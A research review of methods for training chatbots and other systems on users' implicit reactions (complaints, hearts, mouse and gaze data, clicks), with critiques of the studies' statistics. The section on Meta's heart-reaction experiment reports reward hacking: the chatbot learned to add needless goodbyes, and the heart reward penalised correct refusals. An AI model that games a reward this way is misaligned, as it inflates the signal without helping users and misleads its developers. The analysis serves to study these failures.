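Complaints put an upper limit on the share of answers that users liked, which a log of only positive reactions can't do. If people praise only answers they like and complain only about answers they dislike, then users liked between 1% and 83% of the answers in Peng and colleagues' sample. The range is still very wide because most messages contain neither praise nor complaints.

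How often users seem to give feedback depends on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and labelled every user message after the first by hand. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. In 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback.

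Liu and colleagues count a message as negative feedback if the user rephrases the request or asks for information that the answer left out. Peng and colleagues use a classifier that labels a message "neutral" unless there is strong evidence of an opinion, and they treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. The two studies could therefore give the same message opposite labels. If the person with the wine-stained jumper asks how cold the water should be, they may be satisfied and want more detail, or they may have noticed a gap in the answer.

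Automatic labelling adds its own errors. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their hand labels, it was right about only 26% of the messages it marked as positive and 30% of those it marked as negative. Peng and colleagues used a newer model, checked 200 messages by hand, and found its labels mostly accurate. But praise is so rare that a random sample of 200 would contain only about two examples.

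Methods that label an answer using the user's next message can't label the last answer in a conversation, so they provide little information about users who got what they needed and left.

### Turning replies into a reward model

Peng and colleagues sorted follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral engagement, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. If a neutral message closely resembled a positive one from the same user within two turns, they relabelled it as positive, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also used gpt-oss-120b to find cases where users complained because the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request, and corrected the labels in 572 of them. They then discarded the remaining neutral examples, leaving 186,000 examples.

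The relabelling expanded the set of positive examples by 29%, so the final set must contain roughly 55,000 positives and 131,000 negatives. If the ratio of praise to complaints were the same as in the first sample, fewer than 8,000 of the positives would be explicit praise. Most of the positive labels therefore probably depend on the assumption that people ask relevant follow-up questions when they are satisfied. Peng and colleagues checked 20 of the relabelled examples by hand and judged 90% of them correct.

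The reward model, WildReward, learns from the four remaining levels, numbered 1 to 4. For each answer, it estimates the probability that the user's reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

Discarding the neutral messages avoids the worst mistake of the naive classifier, which counts every silence as dislike. It doesn't remove the problem of uneven reaction rates, though. Let u(x) be the chance that a user who likes answer x says something positive, and v(x) the chance that a user who dislikes it complains. Among the answers that keep a label, the odds of a positive one are

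r(x)/(1 − r(x)) · u(x)/v(x)

The labels therefore put answers in the right order if u/v is the same for all of them. This is a weaker requirement than a constant reaction rate, because talkative users may praise and complain more in the same proportion. But the ratio can still differ between kinds of answer. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's code and 60% of its poems. They complain about half of the bad code, because it doesn't run, and praise 2% of the good code. They complain about 10% of the bad poems and praise 5% of the good ones. About 6% of the labels for code would be positive, compared with 43% for poems, although users like both equally.

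On standard tests, in which a reward model has to pick the better answer, WildReward did well in some areas and less well in others. The table compares its 8-billion-parameter version with eight reward models trained on comparisons made by people or language models.

| Test | WildReward | Eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a general test | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard, where style is misleading | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
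| PPE, correct answers | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WildReward outscores its eight rivals where the better answer is the correct one, but ranks in the middle on the test of human preferences. Peng and colleagues attribute the lead to real users' objections to long, wrong answers. That is plausible, since a wrong answer gives people something definite to complain about. But WildReward was built on Qwen3, a language model from 2025, and all eight rivals date from 2024, so a better starting model may account for part of the lead. To measure the value of the logs, researchers would have to train the same starting model on ordinary comparisons.

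Two other results are more directly relevant to the use of logs. With the amount of data held fixed, reward models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently better. WildReward was also much better than its rivals at telling which of 948 held-out answers had received positive feedback and which had received negative feedback. However, the same method labelled both these answers and the training data, so a model could also score well on this second test by learning the method's mistakes.

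Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each prompt and was trained to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. Its average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a rival reward model. When the chatbot wrote all its answers before training instead of during it, the average reached only 58.6.

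The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of the data but had a surprisingly large effect. Without them, a smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in only 28.5% of test cases, down from 90.4%. But it preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal in 97.0% of cases, up from 72.0%. The original labels, which Peng and colleagues call noise, were accurate in the sense of preference used here, because the users did dislike being refused. By changing them, the developers replaced the users' preferences with their own judgement of what a chatbot should do. That may be the right decision, but developers would still have to make it even if they had a better method of reading feedback.

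### Training on complaints alone

Since complaints are more common than praise, Wang, Li and colleagues built a training method that needs only complaints. *DRIFT* doesn't train a separate reward model. It uses DPO and gets its pairs of answers as follows:

- Take an answer that a user complained about, and treat it as the worse one.
- Have the current version of the language model write a new answer. It sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to do better. Treat this answer as the better one.
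- Train on these pairs, then write new answers with the updated model and repeat.

For a new answer a and a disliked answer b, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model. Training lowers the loss by making a more probable, relative to the reference, than b. If both answers came from the current model, they would become more alike as it improved, and the pairs would teach it less and less. Keeping the old, disliked answer in each pair is meant to prevent this.

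Wang, Li and colleagues prove that a small step of this training improves the model on average. They assume that the new answer is often better than the old one by a definite margin, and that favouring it moves the model in a useful direction. The user who complained never sees the new answer, so her feedback can't confirm the first assumption.

Before the main training, *DRIFT* used 491 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied and then satisfied with a revised answer. The paper compares its method with SPIN and IterDPO. SPIN treats answers that satisfied users as better and the model's own answers as worse. IterDPO has the model write both answers, but includes the user's complaint in the prompt for only one of them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds, as judged by language models.

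| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| The 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| IterDPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| *DRIFT*, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| *DRIFT*, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

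*DRIFT* improved on the untrained model by every measure and beat both alternatives. It kept improving for four rounds on WildBench, while the others peaked after the first. However, the win rate overstates its advantage, because judges tend to favour long answers. After adjustment for length, the largest *DRIFT* run was less than one percentage point ahead of the model trained on the 491 pairs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, *DRIFT* was 1.7 points ahead after one round and 0.9 points behind after two.

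It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the complaints. Wang, Li and colleagues ran the same method on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores replace users' reactions. The larger model's WildBench score rose from 55.1 to 59.3, slightly more than with real complaints. The disliked answers also came from older ChatGPT models, and training a newer model away from them might help even if users had been happy with them. The main comparison doesn't include a control that treats randomly chosen old answers as the worse ones.

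### Do complaints make better training data?

Liu and colleagues included a random control, but in a different kind of training. They took 20,000 WildChat requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, once given only the original request and once also given the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. The control used new answers to random requests. They also tried KTO on praised and criticised answers.

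| Training on WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

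MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Choosing requests that had led to complaints helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but hurt Mistral. It helped neither model on WildBench. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but greatly reduced their scores on WildBench.

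Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a complaint often adds something the original request didn't contain, such as a wish for labels on a chart's axes. Training on an answer that grants the wish teaches the model to guess at things nobody asked for, which may hurt when the request is already detailed. A separate comparison fits this explanation. A reward model given only the original WildChat request scored the answer written using the complaint higher than the one written without it in 9% of cases. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure was 44%, so even then the complaint didn't lead to a better answer on average.

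Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users were congratulating the chatbot for agreeing to a request that it should have refused, so a developer who reinforces whatever earns praise would also reinforce this compliance. The comparison uses the automatic labels, and many of the answers labeled as praised weren't. If those errors were random, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

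These results are less encouraging than Peng and colleagues', although both groups used WildChat. Peng and colleagues used a stronger classifier and discarded unclear cases. They also trained a reward model first, which can average out errors across many similar answers before it scores new ones. KTO and imitation train the language model directly on individual examples, so a wrong label affects it more directly. This would explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same labels.

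### Mouse movements and gaze

The way a user reads an answer may show whether it was useful, even if she types nothing. Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 questions and answers in their webcam study. In 695 cases, a worker compared two answers side by side, and in 641 she judged a single answer. The workers chose subjects they had probably heard of but didn't know well. Ten times a second, software recorded the mouse's position and the character the worker seemed to be looking at.

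Chang and colleagues converted each recording into features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which of two answers the worker would say she preferred. Workers generally spent longer on the answer they preferred and read further into it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll.

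Next, they used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10.

| Source of preferences | Correct predictions | Gain in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Text and mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Text, gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

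Text alone predicted the workers' preferences little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Their preferences were hard to predict from the words because all the answers came from capable chatbots and the workers weren't experts. Reading behaviour clearly added information.

The 64% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those they later used for testing, so information from the test cases could influence the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Some of that drop may come from the extra, useless features, so the true figure could lie between the two. Some features also cover the time when workers were filling in their ratings and may already have made up their minds.

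The gains in answer quality are harder to explain. Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions more accurate but roughly halved the improvement in the chatbots' answers. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted noise in the gaze data. Training on preferences predicted from mouse movements also worked better than training on the workers' stated preferences, which the predictions were meant to reproduce. The two runs used different versions of DPO, one of which gives more weight to confident predictions, so the comparison doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them.

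For an ordinary chatbot, the results on single answers matter more than those on comparisons, because users normally see one answer at a time. Chang and colleagues' model barely predicted how a worker would rate a single answer from 1 to 5, explaining only about 5% of the variation (R² of about 0.05). They point out that some workers gave higher ratings than others and that most rarely changed their rating within a session, but a company's users would differ in the same ways. Time spent on a single answer is also ambiguous, because people read slowly both when they are interested and when they are confused.

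The sample is another limitation, since 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. All the participants were experienced at paid online work, knew that the software was recording them and had to judge each answer before they could continue. Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a phone doesn't use a mouse or have to judge the answer before continuing.

Even if it worked well, this reward model couldn't replace an ordinary one. It needs a recording of someone reading the answer, so it can't score an answer that nobody has read. In every round of training, the developer would have to show users the new answers and record them reading.

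The method also intrudes heavily on privacy. It records about 600 positions per minute of reading, each tied to a place in the text. If a user asks about an illness or a divorce, the record could show which sentence made them stop. Chang and colleagues had the workers' consent, stored no video and removed their identifiers. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without asking. In their study, adding gaze data to mouse data raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so there is little reason to use cameras. Mouse tracking is the greater practical concern, because any website can do it and users are unlikely to notice.

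### Reactions compared with what people say they want

Researchers can also ask people what they think of the outputs that get the most reactions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by engagement. They compared the tweets the algorithm selected with those users would have seen in a chronological feed, newest first. They registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

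The algorithm, which selected for reactions, showed more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to the political side that the reader opposes. Users said that these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and that they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen for them.

We would expect this if anger raised the reaction rate t more than the preference r. Engagement with tweets is also an extreme case of people reacting to things they dislike, because it includes furious replies. Similarly, Pang and colleagues' chatbot became more controversial when it selected messages likely to get a reply. A log of hearts should be less vulnerable to anger, since few people give a heart to something that infuriates them.

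The study's result about preference concerns political tweets, so it doesn't show that engagement is bad in general. People may well like the algorithm's choice of jokes or sports news. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of preference. Someone may enjoy an insult aimed at a rival party and still tell a researcher that she doesn't want to see such things. She might be hiding a preference or stating the one she would like a system to act on.

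Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if a feed ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead. It would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more content that agrees with what readers already believe. A chatbot developer who replaced hearts with survey ratings might have the same problem, since people can sincerely prefer to hear that they are right.

### Reactions as instructions to the system

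In Haupt and colleagues' survey, many TikTok users said they try to shape their feeds. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people actually behave differently when they are told what a system learns from. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, then excluded technical failures, inattentive participants and extreme cases, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

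Half the participants were first told that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The others were told that it would learn what people in general like. Everyone then used the player as they would a normal music service. Before the second session, a third of the participants read that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third read that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no new information.

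In fact, the player chose every song in both sessions at random. Cen and colleagues also assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have enjoyed the songs equally on average. Any consistent difference in how the groups behaved must therefore come from what they believed about the system.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who thought listening time mattered most. The experiment changed how readily people reacted, but not r. The figure combines likes and dislikes, so it doesn't show how much t changed for a log that records only likes. Still, a developer who compared the two groups' logs without knowing about the instructions could easily conclude that one group had heard more memorable music.

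One objection is that participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, although it didn't tell anyone which buttons to press. This is good evidence that people think ahead, but if participants used the buttons only to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant difference. They suggest that people may plan ahead out of habit, even when they have nothing to gain. Some participants may also have wanted to be helpful. The distinction hardly matters to a developer reading a log, because both motives change the number of reactions without changing how much people like what they see.

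In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they try to influence real recommendation systems. Some ignore things they like so that they don't get too much of the same. Others use a private browsing window or keep separate accounts for different moods. The survey question included examples of such behaviour, which may have led more people to say yes.

The same design would work for a chatbot. A company could give all its users the same chatbot but tell a random half of them that hearts affect future answers. This would test whether Jin and colleagues' prediction that people give more feedback once they know that models learn from it holds for hearts. It would also show how much the announcement alone could raise the share of answers that get hearts.

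## A randomised live test: training on heart reactions at Meta

A company has to release a chatbot trained on users' reactions to some users, and compare them with others, to learn how people respond to it. Han and colleagues ran such a test on Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. They trained a reward model on heart reactions and used it to train two versions of the chatbot, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to a third version trained without hearts.

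### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down predicted *retention*, which is whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after her first day. Their regression controlled for the number of prompts she sent on that first day, among other factors.

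When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher (an odds ratio of 1.08). The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to about 31.6% staying.

This link is only a correlation. Someone who likes the chatbot from the start may press hearts and also come back, even if pressing hearts doesn't affect whether she returns. The link is also weak at the scale of the live test. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so ten percentage points is 100 times the usual rate. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the largest rise in the test, from 0.1% to 0.128%, would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

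### One heart per thousand messages

To give a heart, a user holds a finger on a message and picks the heart from a menu. Hearts are most common when people treat the chatbot as a companion, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing.

Han and colleagues built a training set of one million answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. A random million would have contained about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share of answers with a heart to 10%, or 100,000. They labelled all the answers without a heart 0, without correcting for satisfied users who don't react, and trained a classifier based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

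Oversampling hearts changes what the scores mean. The odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999 in ordinary traffic and 0.1/0.9 in the training set, which is 111 times higher. If the sampling ignores what the answers say, each answer's odds rise by the same factor. An ideal classifier then gives an answer with true heart probability p the score p′, where

p′/(1 − p′) = 111 · p/(1 − p)

| True chance of a heart | Score after oversampling |
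|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 52.9% |
| 2% | 69.4% |

The scores are far too high as probabilities, but they rank answers correctly because multiplying all odds by the same number doesn't change their order. A developer who needs the true probability p can recover it from the score p′ with p = p′/(p′ + 111(1 − p′)).

However, the order of *average* scores can change. Suppose every answer from chatbot A has a 0.2% chance of a heart, while nine in ten of chatbot B's answers have a 0.05% chance and the rest have a 2% chance. B gets more hearts (0.245% against 0.2%) but has a lower average score (11.7% against 18.2%). Converting each score back to the chance of a heart before averaging would fix this. Han and colleagues compare versions of the chatbot by their average scores and don't describe doing this conversion.

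On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time. It may have done this partly by recognising which kinds of conversation attract hearts, since the two answers usually came from different conversations. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

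They also checked whether a model trained on single answers can learn to compare two answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of answer pairs, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the rest by whether annotators had preferred them. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. This is encouraging for yes-or-no labels in general, but annotators had judged every answer in that dataset, so no answer was labelled 0 just because nobody had reacted to it.

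### Predicting earlier live tests

Before training a chatbot on the scores, Han and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted hearts. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's scores. None of these versions had been trained directly for hearts. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests.

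This correlation is the basis for their proposal to check new versions by score before release. It is quite uncertain because there were only ten versions. Even if they count as independent, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.99. The result also covers only hearts, so it doesn't show that the score predicts what users like.

Later work at Meta gives another reason for caution. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then compared its scores with the results of live tests of engagement. In 286 comparisons, mostly from earlier tests, eight of the classifier's confident predictions were wrong about the direction of the live result. In a later batch of 113 comparisons, 31 of its 72 confident predictions were wrong about the direction.

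All 31 errors came from comparing models in different capability tiers, or broad grades of model strength. Within a tier, none of the 40 confident predictions had the wrong direction, although only 23 matched a statistically significant live result. Li and colleagues removed the wrong-direction errors by combining the score with the models' tiers and other information. Their classifier predicted return visits instead of hearts, so the error rates may not apply to a classifier that predicts hearts. Still, a score that worked for ten past models could fail when a company moves to a much stronger one. It should be safer for comparing variants of a single model, as Han and colleagues did next.

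### Three versions of one chatbot

All three versions started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the chatbot learned from that one, with the usual penalty for drift. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

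Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users randomly assigned to it. The heart results in the table come from this live test. Han and colleagues measured helpfulness, safety violations and wrong refusals offline on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
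| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rise in hearts was large for a change in training alone. The reward model's average score had risen by 18% and 33%; the live gains were somewhat smaller, but within the reported margins of error. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but the length of its answers barely changed.

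Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would make the percentages much smaller without changing the model's predictions. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

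Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, but the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. Its summary says that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety. That is a favourable reading of the moderate version's results, and it is wrong about the aggressive version's helpfulness.

### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because users often give a heart to end a conversation. But a classifier that predicts hearts gives a farewell a high score wherever it appears. The chatbot trained on those scores learned to produce farewells whether or not the user was leaving.

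This is reward hacking, since a needless goodbye raises the score without improving the answer. In one published example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version says goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

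Once a goodbye is in the conversation, the chatbot may also repeat it because it copies the style of its own earlier messages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of copying in Meta's chatbots that play characters. The team hid all emoji from their reward model, but the chatbot's average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training.

Farewells containing "bye" account for little of the gain in hearts. If these messages kept receiving hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, compared with the aggressive version's 28% gain. This count excludes other ways to close a conversation, such as "Have a wonderful day!", and most of the remaining gain probably comes from the warmer tone.

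The moderate version showed a milder form of the same change. Its use of "bye" nearly tripled and its follow-up questions halved, though Han and colleagues say it showed no visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its farewells.

### More liking, more reacting or fewer messages

In the test, training on hearts caused more hearts per message, at least in the aggressive version. We can't tell from this whether users liked the answers more, because a warmer tone could have raised preference r, the reaction rate t or both.

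If t stayed the same, hearts could rise by 28% only if users had liked at most 78% of the baseline's answers, because 78% × 1.28 is about 100%. A survey showing that users liked 85% of them would prove that t had risen. Han and colleagues published no such survey. The lower helpfulness scores and the extra farewells suggest that a rise in t accounts for part of the gain, but annotators rated helpfulness, which isn't the same as whether users liked the answers.

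The measure also depends on the number of messages. Suppose 1,000 conversations have ten messages each and produce ten hearts in total, which is 0.1% of messages. If the chatbot instead ends each conversation after eight messages and the total is still ten hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Since both trained versions tended to close conversations, shorter conversations could explain some of the gain. The published metrics don't include hearts per user or conversation length, either of which would help show whether they do.

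Han and colleagues also don't report retention for the three groups, although retention was a main reason for choosing the heart. Irvine and colleagues did measure it in earlier live tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Their reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%. Like hearts, retention doesn't directly measure how much users like a chatbot, but a cheerful goodbye is less likely to inflate it. Han and colleagues suspect that their chatbot's farewells could increase short-term reactions but reduce long-term engagement.

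### Counting prompts instead of users

The significance test treats every prompt as an independent trial, which gives p = 0.034 for the moderate version and p far below 0.001 for the aggressive one. But Meta randomised users, and one person may send dozens of prompts. If a few people who press hearts constantly land in the same group by chance, that group's rate rises for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

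*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains that ignoring the correlation within each user makes the variance look too small. Dubarry (2015), in *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, warns of the same problem with click rates and calculates the variance from each user's total. Nie and colleagues calculated it the same way in their tests at Meta.

The size of the problem depends on how similar one user's reactions are. If every user sends m prompts and the correlation between two of her reactions is ρ, the variance grows by the factor

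1 + (m − 1)ρ

The moderate version's result would stop being significant at the 5% level if the variance were just 17% larger than reported, which could happen with ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.02. For the aggressive version, the variance would have to be about nine times larger, which would take a correlation of about 0.16 even with 50 prompts per user. The aggressive version's 28% gain is therefore probably real, but the 9.7% gain from the moderate version, which Han and colleagues favour, is uncertain.

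### Refusals that nobody hearts

People rarely give a heart to a chatbot's refusal, even when the refusal is correct. The labelling rule counted each response without a heart as a 0, so the reward model learned to penalise correct refusals.

Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only slightly. They then left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The rise in safety violations suggests that this only partly worked. Peng and colleagues had more success correcting the labels of refusals directly, though their users had complained in writing, which made the cases easier to find.

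### Balancing hearts against other rewards

Han and colleagues defend the heart as a practical proxy that developers should combine with other rewards, and they don't claim that it measures satisfaction. They advise against approving a release on its heart score alone, because that would give too much weight to a positive tone. They also tried several weights for the heart reward and found that a small one increased hearts while reducing helpfulness modestly.

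This is a reasonable defence of using hearts as one reward among several, but the way they combined the rewards weakens it. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. On the prompts for hearts, the heart score alone determined which of the four answers was chosen, so the helpfulness model could not rule out an answer with a needless goodbye. The helpfulness and safety rewards could restrain the chatbot only through what it learned on other prompts.

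The proposed remedy is to optimise for hearts only among answers that already have a high helpfulness score:

maximise the heart score, subject to helpfulness ≥ h

where the developer sets the threshold h. If a user types gibberish, a request for clarification should pass the threshold and a goodbye should fail. If the user has just said good night, a goodbye could pass. Han and colleagues left this for future work. It should stop the crudest farewells, but it can't catch anything that the helpfulness model overlooks. Among the answers that pass, training would still favour whichever gets the most hearts, even if users like another one more.

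### Later live tests

Nie and colleagues came to a more cautious conclusion about the same kind of signal. They trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation. They judged such models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumb on a clarifying question and press it on the final answer, so the models favour long answers over questions.
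- Users tend to press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. This matches the farewells in the earlier study.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between kinds of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can score well by recognising the request.
- The models rely too much on the mood of earlier messages instead of the latest answer.

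They used annotators' comparisons as the main reward and kept only the models for thumbs up and continuing, as extra scores for choosing training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. Each version changed many things at once, so these tests don't isolate the effect of users' reactions.

The eighth, version 12, shows that annotators' comparisons don't prevent reward hacking either. On users' prompts, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then recommended keeping that figure below 65%. Their results don't fully fit this rule, because version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in the share of users who engaged.

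Advertising is a cleaner test of training on reactions. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past click rates as the reward to train a model that rewrites ads. Their reward model learned from pairs of ads that differed only in the text, so differences in the image or target audience couldn't bias it. Thousands of people had seen each text, so its click rate was measurable.

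Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate selected ads, and analysed the results by advertiser. Over ten weeks, the click rate was 6.7% higher with the new model (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more variations to choose from.

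*AIGQ* (2026) describes a similar test of a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day randomised comparison, retraining the system daily on click rates produced more clicks than leaving it unchanged. Clicks are closer to the goal in advertising and shopping than hearts are in conversation, though Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues point out that advertisers ultimately want purchases, which were too rare to train on.

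## Company reports on systems trained on their users' reactions

Several companies have described how they train products on what their users do. These first-hand reports can describe details only the company knows, such as which reward its engineers used, how often they retrained and what went wrong. But companies choose what to publish, outsiders can't rerun the tests, and many reported gains come without sample sizes or margins of error. The reports are therefore better evidence about methods and failures than about how much a product improved. An admitted failure deserves more trust than a reported gain because a company has little reason to invent a failure.

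### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. She can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, one that the user doesn't accept earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

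0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of it being accepted is at least 25%. Rewards of 1 − τ for an accepted suggestion and −τ for a rejected one would set the threshold at any other value τ. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model could go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

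A separate filter could also decide which suggestions to show. Jain cites a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, scored each suggestion with a small model with 11 inputs and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the Tab model to make this decision, so that it could use everything the model had learned about code.

The training uses a *policy gradient*. The model chooses partly at random, and each choice becomes more or less probable in proportion to its reward:

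gradient of the average reward = average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's choice, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability of that choice. The formula holds only if the choices come from the model being trained. After one update, the logged choices come from the previous version, so Cursor releases the updated version and collects new reactions. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

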